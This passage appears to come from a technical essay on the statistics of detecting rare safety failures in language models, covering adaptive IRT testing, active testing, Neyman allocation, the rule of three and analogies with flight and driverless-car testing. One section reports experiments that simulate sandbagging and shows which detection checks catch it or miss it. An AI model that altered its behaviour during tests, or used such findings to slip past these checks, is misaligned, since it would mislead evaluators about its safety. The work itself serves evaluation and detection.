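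Scoring can hide such failures even when the tester runs every item. The equation for θ weights each response by the item's discrimination, whereas a plain average counts every failure equally. A surprising failure on an item with a discrimination of 0.2 lowers the estimate about a tenth as much as one on an item with a discrimination of 2. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, points out that this weighting can give two models with the same accuracy different ability estimates.

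### Five traps in a thousand items

An invented example shows the difference between failures that adaptive selection discards and failures that any single run would miss. A benchmark has 1,000 items, including five, the traps, that every calibration model passes. A new model behaves like a good model on the other 995 items but has a defect that makes it fail the traps every time.

An adaptive test never selects the traps, because either the tester removed them during cleaning or they have the lowest information in the bank. A random sample of 10 items includes at least one trap about 5 percent of the time, and a sample of 100 does about 41 percent of the time. The full benchmark includes all five.

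Suppose instead the new model fails each trap only once in 10,000 responses. The full benchmark asks each trap once, so the chance of seeing any failure on them is about one in 2,000. The tester will almost certainly conclude that the model handles all five safely.

| Test | Chance of a failure on a trap, if traps fail every time | Chance, if traps fail once in 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Short adaptive test | 0% | 0% |
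| 10 random items | 5% | 0.0005% |
| 100 random items | 41% | 0.005% |
| Full benchmark, run once | 100% | 0.05% |

The choice of items decides whether the tester finds the defect in the first case, but it hardly matters in the second, where only repeating the same items many times would help. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses the second case by choosing which prompts to repeat after a first, shallow round of testing. It notes that methods for choosing test items efficiently typically aim to estimate a model's performance rather than to find the failures that the first round missed.

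Real benchmarks have hidden failures that resemble the traps. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 15 older benchmarks of mathematics, logic, reading and similar skills. Developers had largely stopped using such benchmarks once models scored around 90 to 95 percent, because they attributed the remaining errors to faulty questions and answer keys. To test that assumption, Vendrow and colleagues gave samples of the questions to several leading models, inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones.

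The assumption was partly right. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions and answer keys caused more than half of the apparent failures. But genuine failures remained, and on most of the corrected benchmarks, no model scored 100 percent. Some of these failures were rare across a benchmark but very common on a certain type of question. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time.

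The models dated from January 2025 and the tasks had nothing to do with safety, so the failure rates don't carry over to current safety tests. The parallel with the traps is also inexact, because several models shared these failures and calibration might well have kept the items. The failures went unnoticed because developers had retired whole benchmarks as too easy, and a selection rule skips single items for the same reason. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) cites this work for a remaining failure rate of around 0.1 percent for OpenAI's o1 model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It adds that methods for selecting informative items and adapting difficulty are aimed at benchmarks on which models haven't yet reached this level of reliability.

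*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* offers some evidence on how often an item's result differs from a near-certain prediction. Developers at Meta frequently changed a data-analysis agent and tested it on a benchmark of 519 questions. One way to save effort was to skip questions with stable results and assume the results would not change. The strictest version of this method skipped only questions that had given the same result in every routine run over the previous seven days, with at least five results for each.

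About 18 percent of the questions, or roughly 95, met this condition. The estimated pass rate was off by an average of 0.81 percentage points, or about four questions per run. More than four results may have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out, but missing results in some runs may also account for part of the error. Some of the results that were assumed to stay stable probably did change, but this assumption barely affected the ranking of the runs, which had a correlation of 0.997 with the full benchmark's ranking.

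### In defence of adaptive testing

Testers mostly use adaptive tests on safety benchmarks to rank models or predict their full scores. Skipping an item that every earlier model passed does not make the ranking or prediction less accurate if the new model would pass it too.

This defence depends on the new model resembling the earlier ones on the skipped items. If it doesn't, even the ranking can be wrong. In Spagliardi and colleagues' results for Anthropic Red Team, 67 models have safety scores above 0.95, and the average gap between neighbouring models is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Five trap failures among the 1,000 items would lower a model's score by half a percentage point and its rank by about seven places, but a test that skipped the traps would not show this.

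Adaptive testing also finds many failures. For a very safe model, the most informative items are the hardest ones in the bank, because it might fail those. A model of ability 4 fails an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 about 2 percent of the time. It would fail an average of 0.36 out of 20 such items, compared with 10 out of 20 items matched to its ability. When Hofmann and colleagues tested a model at successive points in its training, the selected items went from very easy to progressively harder. Someone who wants examples of how a safe model goes wrong will get far more from adaptive testing than from random items.

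This works only if the bank contains hard enough items. A model that scores 0.999 on Anthropic Red Team has failed one item in 1,000, so few of the items can have close to even odds of making it fail. The hardest items are also not necessarily the most dangerous. An item's difficulty depends on how many models respond unsafely, so a mildly improper request that most models answer counts as harder than a plain request for a weapon that nearly all of them refuse.

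A defender could add that the same weakness may cause both common and rare failures. If so, a model that does well on hard items will also fail less often on easy ones, and θ will be a reasonable guide to both kinds of failure. This is plausible for a general weakness in handling harmful requests, but less so for a narrow defect. The Llama and Qwen models that Angell and colleagues compared tied on single responses but not over 10,000 samples, which is also some reason for caution.

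Much of the worry concerns claims that the developers of these methods don't make. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that shortening a benchmark doesn't widen its scope or show that the same items will stay informative for future models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* holds that a short test can be relied on only for the properties that its developers checked, and that errors in the tail need attention when they could change a decision. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* concedes that accurate scores and rankings don't directly show how many harmful changes a short test would miss, or how often it would alter a decision to release. It recommends running the full benchmark periodically alongside the short one. None of these works supports treating a good result on ten items as evidence that a model has no rare defects.

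The full benchmark never covered most rare failures. Suppose that one prompt in a million from the reference distribution makes a model fail. A benchmark of 5,000 prompts drawn from that distribution would have a 0.5 percent chance of including such a prompt. Benchmark authors instead write or collect prompts that are likely to cause trouble, which improves the odds for the kinds of failure they have thought of but may do nothing for the rest. Spagliardi and colleagues propose using the effort saved by a short test to cover a wider range of benchmarks. For a failure that nothing in AIR-Bench would provoke, even one item from a different benchmark could be more useful than the 5,688 AIR-Bench items that the six-item test leaves out.

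## Can item selection be changed to keep rare failures in the test?

Testers can keep items whose results are almost certain in advance in a short test by reserving places for them, or by choosing items for their expected loss instead of how much they reveal about ability. Either change can expose a failure that a model shows every time on particular items. But a failure that appears once in thousands of tries still takes thousands of tries to see, however the tester chooses the items.

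### Quotas

A quota reserves part of the test for items that the information rule would skip. Spagliardi and colleagues tried this with one of their fixed lists. They divided each benchmark's items into four equal groups by difficulty and took items from each group in turn. Within a group, they still took whichever item most reduced the standard errors of the calibration models' ability estimates. The table shows how closely the rankings matched the full benchmark's ranking with and without the quota.

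| Benchmark | Items | Without quota | With quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SafetyBench | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The quota improved the ranking on three benchmarks and worsened it on two, so reserving places for easy items need not reduce accuracy much. But it may select the wrong easy items, because within the easiest quarter the rule still ranks items higher if the calibration models disagreed on them. The traps in the earlier example, which every calibration model passes and a new model always fails, would rank last in their group, if the cleaning had not already removed them.

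Choosing at random within each group avoids this problem. If the tester keeps all 1,000 items, including the five traps, and draws 25 at random from each quarter, the test will include at least one trap about 41 percent of the time. That is no better than drawing 100 items at random from the whole benchmark. To include traps more often, the tester has to draw a larger share of the test from the easy items. Drawing all 100 items from the easiest quarter would include at least one trap 92 percent of the time, but would measure ability badly.

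*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* describes developers who use a difficulty quota in their daily work. They sort their 519 questions by difficulty, cut the list into equal slices, one for each question in the test, and take the middle question from each. With 100 questions, their estimated pass rate was off by an average of 2.65 percentage points, compared with 2.94 for random questions. An adaptive test that tracked several abilities did better, at 1.97, but they chose the quota because it was simpler to run and gave every version of the agent the same questions. The developers can therefore see directly when a new version fails an easy question in the test that earlier versions passed.

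Quotas by category protect against narrow defects but make the test longer. Taking one item from each of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories makes a test of 314 items instead of six. That test would catch a model that fails every item in one category. If the model fails only six of a category's 18 items, one randomly chosen item has a one-in-three chance of catching the defect, and five items have a 91 percent chance. A test with five items per category would have 1,570 items, more than a quarter of the benchmark.

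### Several traits, and slips

An adaptive test can also track more than one ability, which helps with a weakness that is common among models but unrelated to their general tendency to respond safely. Items that measure such a weakness have discriminations near zero when the test estimates a single θ, but adding a second trait can make them informative.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a separate 25-item test for each of their three factors. The truthfulness test's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.73 with their ranking on TruthfulQA. The correlation fell to 0.60 when a single test spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of 65 models to 109,564 items, mostly on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Their adaptive test,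 which tracks several abilities at once, used 16 items to predict scores on 112 tasks that it had not sampled, with an average error below seven percentage points.

However, near-certain items still provide almost no information when the model has more traits. In Krumdick and colleagues' model, an item's information is a matrix with one row and one column for each trait, but the whole matrix is still multiplied by P(1 − P), so every entry is tiny when P is 0.999999. The fitting procedure also needs variation in the data. If no calibration model ever showed a particular kind of failure, the procedure cannot construct a trait for it.

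Another option is to let the IRT model allow for slips, in which an able test-taker fails an easy item:

P(safe) = d / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new parameter d is the highest probability of a safe response at any level of ability, so 1 − d is the slip rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a four-parameter model with this ceiling and also a floor, for items that even weak AI models sometimes pass. It never outperformed the two-parameter model. On the largest benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, it required estimating about 5,000 parameters from the responses of about 170 AI models. By one of their statistical criteria, a floor alone was worth adding on only one benchmark, HarmBench, perhaps because its grader is lenient on some items.

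Even a well-fitted slip parameter would push easy items further down the order. For any curve of this kind, the information about ability is the square of the slope divided by P(1 − P). If a model that never slipped would fail an item once in a million tries, a slip rate of one in 1,000 hardly changes the slope but makes failures about 1,000 times as common. The information therefore falls by a factor of about 1,000, because a failure on the item is now probably a slip, which is poor evidence of low ability.

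The slip parameter is more useful for prediction, because it stops the fitted curve from implying a failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is one in 1,000. But the tester can only estimate the slip rate by giving easy items many times, and a rule that selects items for their information about θ will not select them.

### Improbable response patterns

Person-fit statistics look for unusual failures after the test, instead of changing which items the tester asks. The one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, called l_z, starts from the log-probability of all the model's responses at its estimated ability:

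l = Σ [xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

As before, xⱼ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The statistic l_z is l minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation, with both calculated from the IRT model. A strongly negative l_z means the response pattern is improbable for a test-taker of that ability.

In some runs, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious. These runs are examples of sandbagging, which means deliberately altering behaviour during a test. The researchers used three wordings of the instruction, and in some further runs they applied it to every HarmBench item. They flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, the threshold that gives a 10 percent false-alarm rate.

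| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Items with the trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Models that were cautious everywhere mostly escaped the first check because they looked like ordinary models with higher ability. Comparing the new ability estimate with an earlier one caught 84 percent of these runs, and the two checks together caught 94 to 97 percent of runs in every group. The comparison requires an estimate from a time when the model was behaving normally. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that models trained to sandbag might be harder to catch than models told to do so.

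These results came from tests of 196 items, and a repeat with 100 items and one of the wordings gave similar results. Neither test was adaptive. The more closely an adaptive test matches items to ability, the less person-fit can detect, because P gets closer to 0.5. When P is 0.5, a safe response and an unsafe one both add ln 0.5 to l, so neither can be surprising. If every item had even odds, all patterns of responses would be equally probable, and l_z could not be calculated because its standard deviation would be zero. Real adaptive tests don't match items to ability that closely.

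An easy item can have a large effect on l_z. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of responding safely to each of 100 items, and its responses are exactly typical, with an l_z of 0. The tester then adds one item with a predicted 99.9 percent chance of a safe response, and the model fails it. This failure lowers l_z to about −1.05, enough to flag the run.

The tester should repeat the item before treating such a failure as a defect. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same online models more than once, the typical model's result changed on 2.8 percent of the items in one benchmark and on 25 percent of those in TruthfulQA, where small differences in wording can change the grade.

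### Active testing

Quotas and adaptive tests both change the mixture of items, so the raw pass rate no longer estimates the full-benchmark rate. Active testing corrects for this by weighting the results. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed the method for cases where labelling the test data is expensive. They draw items at random but with unequal probabilities, and give each result a weight that makes up for how often the item would be drawn. If the tester may draw an item more than once, the estimate of the average loss is

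(1/M) Σ lossᵢ / (Nqᵢ)

Here N is the number of items in the pool, M is the number of draws, and qᵢ is the probability of choosing item i on each draw. For a safety item, the loss can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe response. An item that is twice as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts half as much. The estimate is right on average as long as every item that could fail has some chance of being chosen. Kossen and colleagues use a slightly more complicated weight because they never draw the same item twice. Both weights are based on importance sampling, which engineers also use to measure very rare failures.

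One method makes each item's probability of selection proportional to its expected loss, as predicted by a second model called a surrogate. On three image-classification datasets, it needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same precision. The method is weakest on items that the tested model gets wrong with high confidence. When the tested model's own uncertainty was used to predict its losses, some predictions were too low by orders of magnitude. Using a group of separately trained models instead avoided most of these errors. As a precaution, the method also gave every item a minimum probability of selection.

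An invented case shows why the minimum matters. In a pool of 1,000 items, the surrogate's prediction for one item is so confident that the item has only a one in 100,000 chance of selection per draw. The tested model always fails it. In 100 draws, the tester has about a 0.1 percent chance of choosing the item. If it is chosen, its weight is 100, and this one failure adds 100 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, when its true contribution is 0.1 points. The estimate is unbiased because the errors average out over many runs, but every single run gets the item's contribution wrong. If the tester makes half the draws uniformly at random, no weight can exceed 2, and the item comes up in about 5 percent of runs.

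*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to text classification. A surrogate with seven billion parameters was good enough to choose items for a model ten times its size, and active testing typically reduced the error by 25 to 50 percent compared with random sampling. It failed in one case, where a strong surrogate was confident about items that had wrong labels. Of the 45 items with the highest losses, 75 percent were mislabelled. The same problem can arise in safety tests when a grader wrongly marks a response to an easy item as unsafe, because the mistake gets the same large weight as a real failure.

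The weights can cause more trouble when models write out their answers instead of choosing a category. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the weighted estimate did no better than uniform sampling on four benchmarks. Surrogates were often confident about items on which the larger model was not, and the resulting weights dominated the estimate. They therefore divided the items into five groups according to how much the surrogate's ten answers to each item disagreed, sampled at random within each group, and weighted each group's average by the group's size. This estimate is unbiased however they allocate the tests among the groups, provided every group gets at least one.

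They gave more tests to groups with more disagreement, but added a constant to the formula so that even the most certain group would stay in the test. With the constant they chose, an item on which the surrogate always gives the same answer is at least 60 percent as likely to be tested as one from the most uncertain group possible. The method still reached the precision of uniform sampling with 23 percent fewer labels on average. This shows that a short test can include many near-certain items and remain efficient, but not that the method finds rare safety failures, because the benchmarks were exams with clear answers.

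### Weighting tests by loss

Active testing usually estimates the average result over the pool, which can count an insult and a recipe for a nerve agent equally. A tester who cares about severity can instead divide the inputs into groups and estimate the expected loss. If W is a group's share of use, L is the loss from one failure in that group, and p is the probability of failure, then the expected loss per use is the sum of W·L·p over the groups.

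The tester runs n tests on each group, with inputs drawn at random from it, and estimates p by the share of failures. The variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n, so the variance of the estimated total loss is

Σ W²L²p(1 − p)/n

One more test in a group reduces this sum by about W²L²p(1 − p)/n². In the best split, the reduction is the same in every group, because otherwise the tester could gain by moving a test from one group to another. Setting the reductions equal and taking square roots gives

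n proportional to W·L·√(p(1 − p))

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published the general rule in 1934. It gives rare failures much more weight than Fisher information does. For items with the same discrimination, a failure probability of 0.0001 gives 1/900 as much information about ability as a failure probability of 0.1. The square root in Neyman allocation changes that ratio to 1/30, and a large L can give the rarer failure more weight than the common one.

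Suppose group A makes up 99 percent of use, with a loss of 1 per failure and a failure probability of 0.1. Group B makes up 1 percent, with a loss of 10,000 per failure and a failure probability of 0.0001. Then W·L·√(p(1 − p)) is 0.297 for A and about 1.0 for B, so B should get 77 percent of the tests. B accounts for only 9 percent of the expected loss (0.010 out of 0.109), but it needs more tests because its contribution is harder to measure than A's. The table compares three ways to divide 10,000 tests.

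| Split | Tests of A | Tests of B | Standard error of expected loss | Chance of seeing no failure in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By share of use | 9,900 | 100 | 0.100 | 99% |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.015 | 61% |
| Neyman | 2,290 | 7,710 | 0.013 | 46% |

Splitting by share of use gives a standard error nearly as large as the expected loss. The Neyman split reduces the standard error by a factor of almost eight. Even with the Neyman split, the tester sees no failure in B 46 percent of the time and then estimates B's loss as zero, when the true value is 0.010. One failure gives an estimate of 0.013, and two give 0.026.

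The equal split does almost as well as the best one, and the tester can use it without knowing p or L. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives a related result for training forecasting models. If developers weight rare events by the ratio of common cases to rare ones, and the two classes are equally variable before weighting, the best split changes from proportional to equal. In general, though, an equal split wastes tests on groups where failures would do little harm.

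### When the rates and losses are unknown

The Neyman rule requires the failure probability p and the loss L, which the tester doesn't know. A mistake about p changes the allocation less than a mistake about L of the same proportion, because the rule uses the square root of p. If the tester believes that B's failure probability is one in a million, a hundred times too low, B's share of the tests falls from 77 to 25 percent. If the tester instead underestimates B's loss by a factor of a hundred, B's share falls to 3 percent.

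Estimating p from a small pilot test and then applying the rule would usually leave B with no more tests. A pilot of 100 tests on B would show no failures 99 percent of the time, which would make the estimated p zero. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025), which concerns errors in patient data, describes how estimates of variability are volatile in the first rounds and how a group's next sample can shrink to zero.

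*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) proposes a method that, before each test, draws a plausible value for each group's variability from a probability distribution that is wide when the group has had few tests. The method then tests the group where, given those values, one more result would reduce the variance most. A group with no failures so far therefore keeps some chance of selection. In a trial on a dataset of online comments, the method's squared error was within about 8 percent of the ideal split's and 7 to 14 percent lower than with equal groups. Rules that relied directly on small pilots sometimes did more than ten times worse.

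A simpler precaution is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary safe response to B's record, so that the tester starts by assuming B is dangerous and relaxes that assumption only as evidence accumulates. After 100 real tests without a failure, the estimate of p is 1/102, and the rule gives B 97 percent of the next tests. After 7,000 such tests, B's share is still 80 percent.

Morikawa and colleagues show that when tests differ in cost, the best number of tests in each group is the usual number divided by the square root of the cost per test. If every response in group B needs an expert grader and costs a hundred times as much as one in group A, B should get 25 percent of the tests, which would use 97 percent of the budget.

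None of these methods estimates the loss L, so someone has to decide how much worse a working weapon recipe is than an insult. In this example, doubling B's loss would double the ratio of B's tests to A's. The groups also have to separate severe failures from mild ones. If group A contained a few requests that could cause a disaster, but a tester assigned every failure in A a loss of 1, the Neyman split would still reduce A's tests from 9,900 to 2,290.

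## How many ordinary samples does a rare failure take?

Plain sampling means drawing inputs and responses as they would occur in use and counting the failures. To be reasonably sure that a model fails less than once in a million tries, a tester needs about three million responses without a failure. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10 percent takes about 100 million responses.

### The rule of three

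Suppose every response has the same probability p of being a failure, and the responses are independent, so one result doesn't change the odds of the next. One response is safe with probability 1 − p, and n responses are all safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each response has a small probability p of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n responses depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures. If p is one in a million, the chance is 0.1 percent after 1,000 responses, 63 percent after a million, and 95 percent after three million.

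A tester who has seen n safe responses and no failures can use the same formula to put an upper limit on p. The usual limit is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

If a run of n independent samples contains no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If the run contains one failure, the 95 percent limit is about 4.7/n.

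*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95 percent confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

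A model has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it gets through three million trials without a failure only 5 percent of the time. At one in ten million, it passes 74 percent of the time.

### Measuring the rate

Estimating p takes more responses than ruling it out. The standard error of the observed share of failures is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is about 1/√(np). Setting this equal to a target r gives

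n ≈ 1/(p·r²)

Estimating a failure rate of p = 0.0001 with a relative error of 10 percent takes a million responses, about 100 of them failures. The relative error depends only on the number of failures, so 100 failures give the same precision whether they come from a thousand responses or a billion. Ten failures in 10,000 responses give an estimate of 1 in 1,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

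| Failure probability | Clean responses needed to rule it out | Responses needed to measure it to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

Whether three million trials are affordable depends on the task. If a short chatbot reply costs a tenth of a cent to generate and grade (an invented price), three million replies cost €3,000. If each trial is instead a task that takes the model hours and costs €10, three million trials cost €30 million.

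### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues used plain sampling to draw 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, or about 3.1 million responses per model. They did this partly to check a method based on importance sampling that uses less compute. One of the requests asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. The table compares the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response across all samples with the share that did so in a single greedy (zero-temperature) response.

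| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from five requests to about 232. The model had tied with Qwen2.5-7B on greedy responses. As samples accumulated, it at first answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it answered more.

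A reversal like this can happen when one model has many requests with a tiny failure probability and the other has fewer requests with a larger one. A request that fails on average once in 1,000 tries has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 samples. A request that fails on average once in 10,000 tries has only a 10 percent chance of failing in 1,000 samples, and it takes 10,000 samples to reach 63 percent.

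The 74 percent is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response, not the probability that any one response is harmful. A request counts the same whether it produced one harmful response or 5,000, so the figure matters most when someone keeps repeating a request or many people make the same one. The comparison also changes both the number of responses and the sampling method, and a single random response might be harmful more or less often than a greedy one. But the share of requests with a harmful response rose steadily as the samples accumulated, so repetition explains much of the increase. For the 26 percent of requests that produced no harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three in 10,000 on each one's failure probability.

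### Repeated prompts

Three million responses to 313 requests cover only 313 of the things users might ask, so they can't be treated as three million independent draws. Suppose a model fails every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, so its failure probability is one in 10,000. A tester draws 1,000 prompts at random and samples 3,000 responses to each. There is a 90 percent chance that none of the 1,000 prompts triggers the failure, in which case all three million responses are safe. Applying the rule of three to the responses then gives an upper limit on the failure probability of one in a million, which is 100 times too low. Applying it to the 1,000 prompts gives a limit of three in 1,000, which is correct but much weaker.

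In less extreme cases, the tester can calculate how much the repetition costs. With m prompts and k responses to each, the variance of the estimated failure probability is

[p(1 − p)/(mk)] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. When ρ is 0, all mk responses count in full. When ρ is 1, the repeats add nothing. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the three million responses in this example are worth about 97,000 independent ones.

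Failures cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* tested models on school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. In three cases, it traced 81 to 86 percent of a model's failures to a single value, such as 2/7 for the fraction of golf balls that were blue. The rule of three still holds despite this clustering if the tester draws a new prompt at random for every response. For a fixed budget, the best way to estimate the overall failure probability is therefore to sample one response to each of many prompts. To estimate the failure probability of one particular prompt, the tester has to repeat it.

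### Aircraft software and driverless cars

The same arithmetic applies to flight software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail once in ten billion hours on average. Observing one failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

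They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program had fallen from 0.98 per input to about 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after programmers fixed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

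The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly takes as much testing as measuring the rate of any other rare failure.

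Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that run much faster in testing than in use. Software that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 1.3 years of testing. The exception didn't help with flight software, which receives about ten inputs a second. It helps more with language models, because testers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for users to type. But a popular chatbot answers so many queries that a failure rate of one in a million may be far too high.

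Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and showed that the demanding targets were not excessive. Even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Their data from a command and control system also show that debugging had diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

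They stressed that a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. The tester can regain confidence only by running the repaired version for a long time without a failure. A developer who retrains a language model to remove one failure has the same problem, because the old version's failure-free trials are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

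*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives the miles a self-driving fleet would need to drive for each of three purposes, at 95 percent confidence.

| Purpose | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
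| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far, and about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving them before release.

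In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, Jones (2025) called the 400 years "just silly." A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads amounts to releasing them, so most of the evidence would arrive too late to inform the release decision.

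Waymo's robotaxis have since driven enough miles to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers, but death rates are harder to compare. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, which is more than enough to establish a difference. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, puts the driverless total at 271 million miles, over which human drivers at the 2013 rate would have caused about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that total would fall just short of the 275 million miles in the table.

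All these figures assume that the cars and their surroundings stay the same throughout. In an exchange that Jones quotes, Strigini agrees that this assumption is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under the most favourable assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

### What other evidence can add

Nobody tests a car or a chatbot knowing nothing else about it. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a prior on the failure rate, which the test results then update. In the version that Littlewood and Strigini use, the prior works like a record of a imaginary failures in b imaginary trials. After n real trials with x failures, the expected failure rate is about

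(a + x)/(b + n)

If the tester's prior is equivalent to having seen one failure in 1,000 trials, 10,000 clean trials lower the expected failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 11,000. If the prior is equivalent to one failure in a million trials, the same test lowers the expected rate by only 1 percent. The tester can then claim a rate of about one in a million, but nearly all the support for that claim comes from the prior. By one calculation, a tester with no prior knowledge should give software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing only an even chance of running for another 1,000.

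Few testers could defend a complete prior, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) requires only a partial belief, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Its method then uses the prior that fits this belief and gives the most pessimistic conclusion. Suppose a tester is 80 percent sure that a model's failure rate is no more than one in ten million, and wants to be 95 percent sure that it is no more than one in a million. The most pessimistic prior puts the other 20 percent just above one in a million, where failures are hardest to detect. The tester then needs about 1.7 million clean trials. A tester who starts 90 percent sure needs about 830,000, and one who starts 95 percent sure needs none. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that this approach could make road testing feasible if confidence is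 already fairly high.

Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds of evidence that could justify the initial confidence and found that each has limits. If nothing was known at first about how often a development method succeeds, and it has since succeeded on all ten products, its expected chance of succeeding on the next is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 percent. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining the evidence supports a stronger claim, but they did not think the gain would reach the several orders of magnitude that flight software required.

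Another approach is to design the system so that no single component has to be so reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry set one in 10,000 per demand as the lowest failure probability that could be assumed for safety-critical software, and relied on separate protection as well. A chatbot's developer can similarly add a filter that blocks harmful responses. If the model produces a harmful response once in 1,000 tries and the filter misses one in 1,000 of those responses, a harmful response gets through once in a million tries.

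However, the filter's miss rate has to hold for this model's own harmful responses, which might be the hardest for the filter to catch. If it misses one in ten of them, harm gets through once in 10,000 tries. To rule out a miss rate above one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 of the model's real failures, and the filter has to catch every one. Collecting that many failures takes three million responses, as many as testing the whole system would have taken.

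### Errors in the grader

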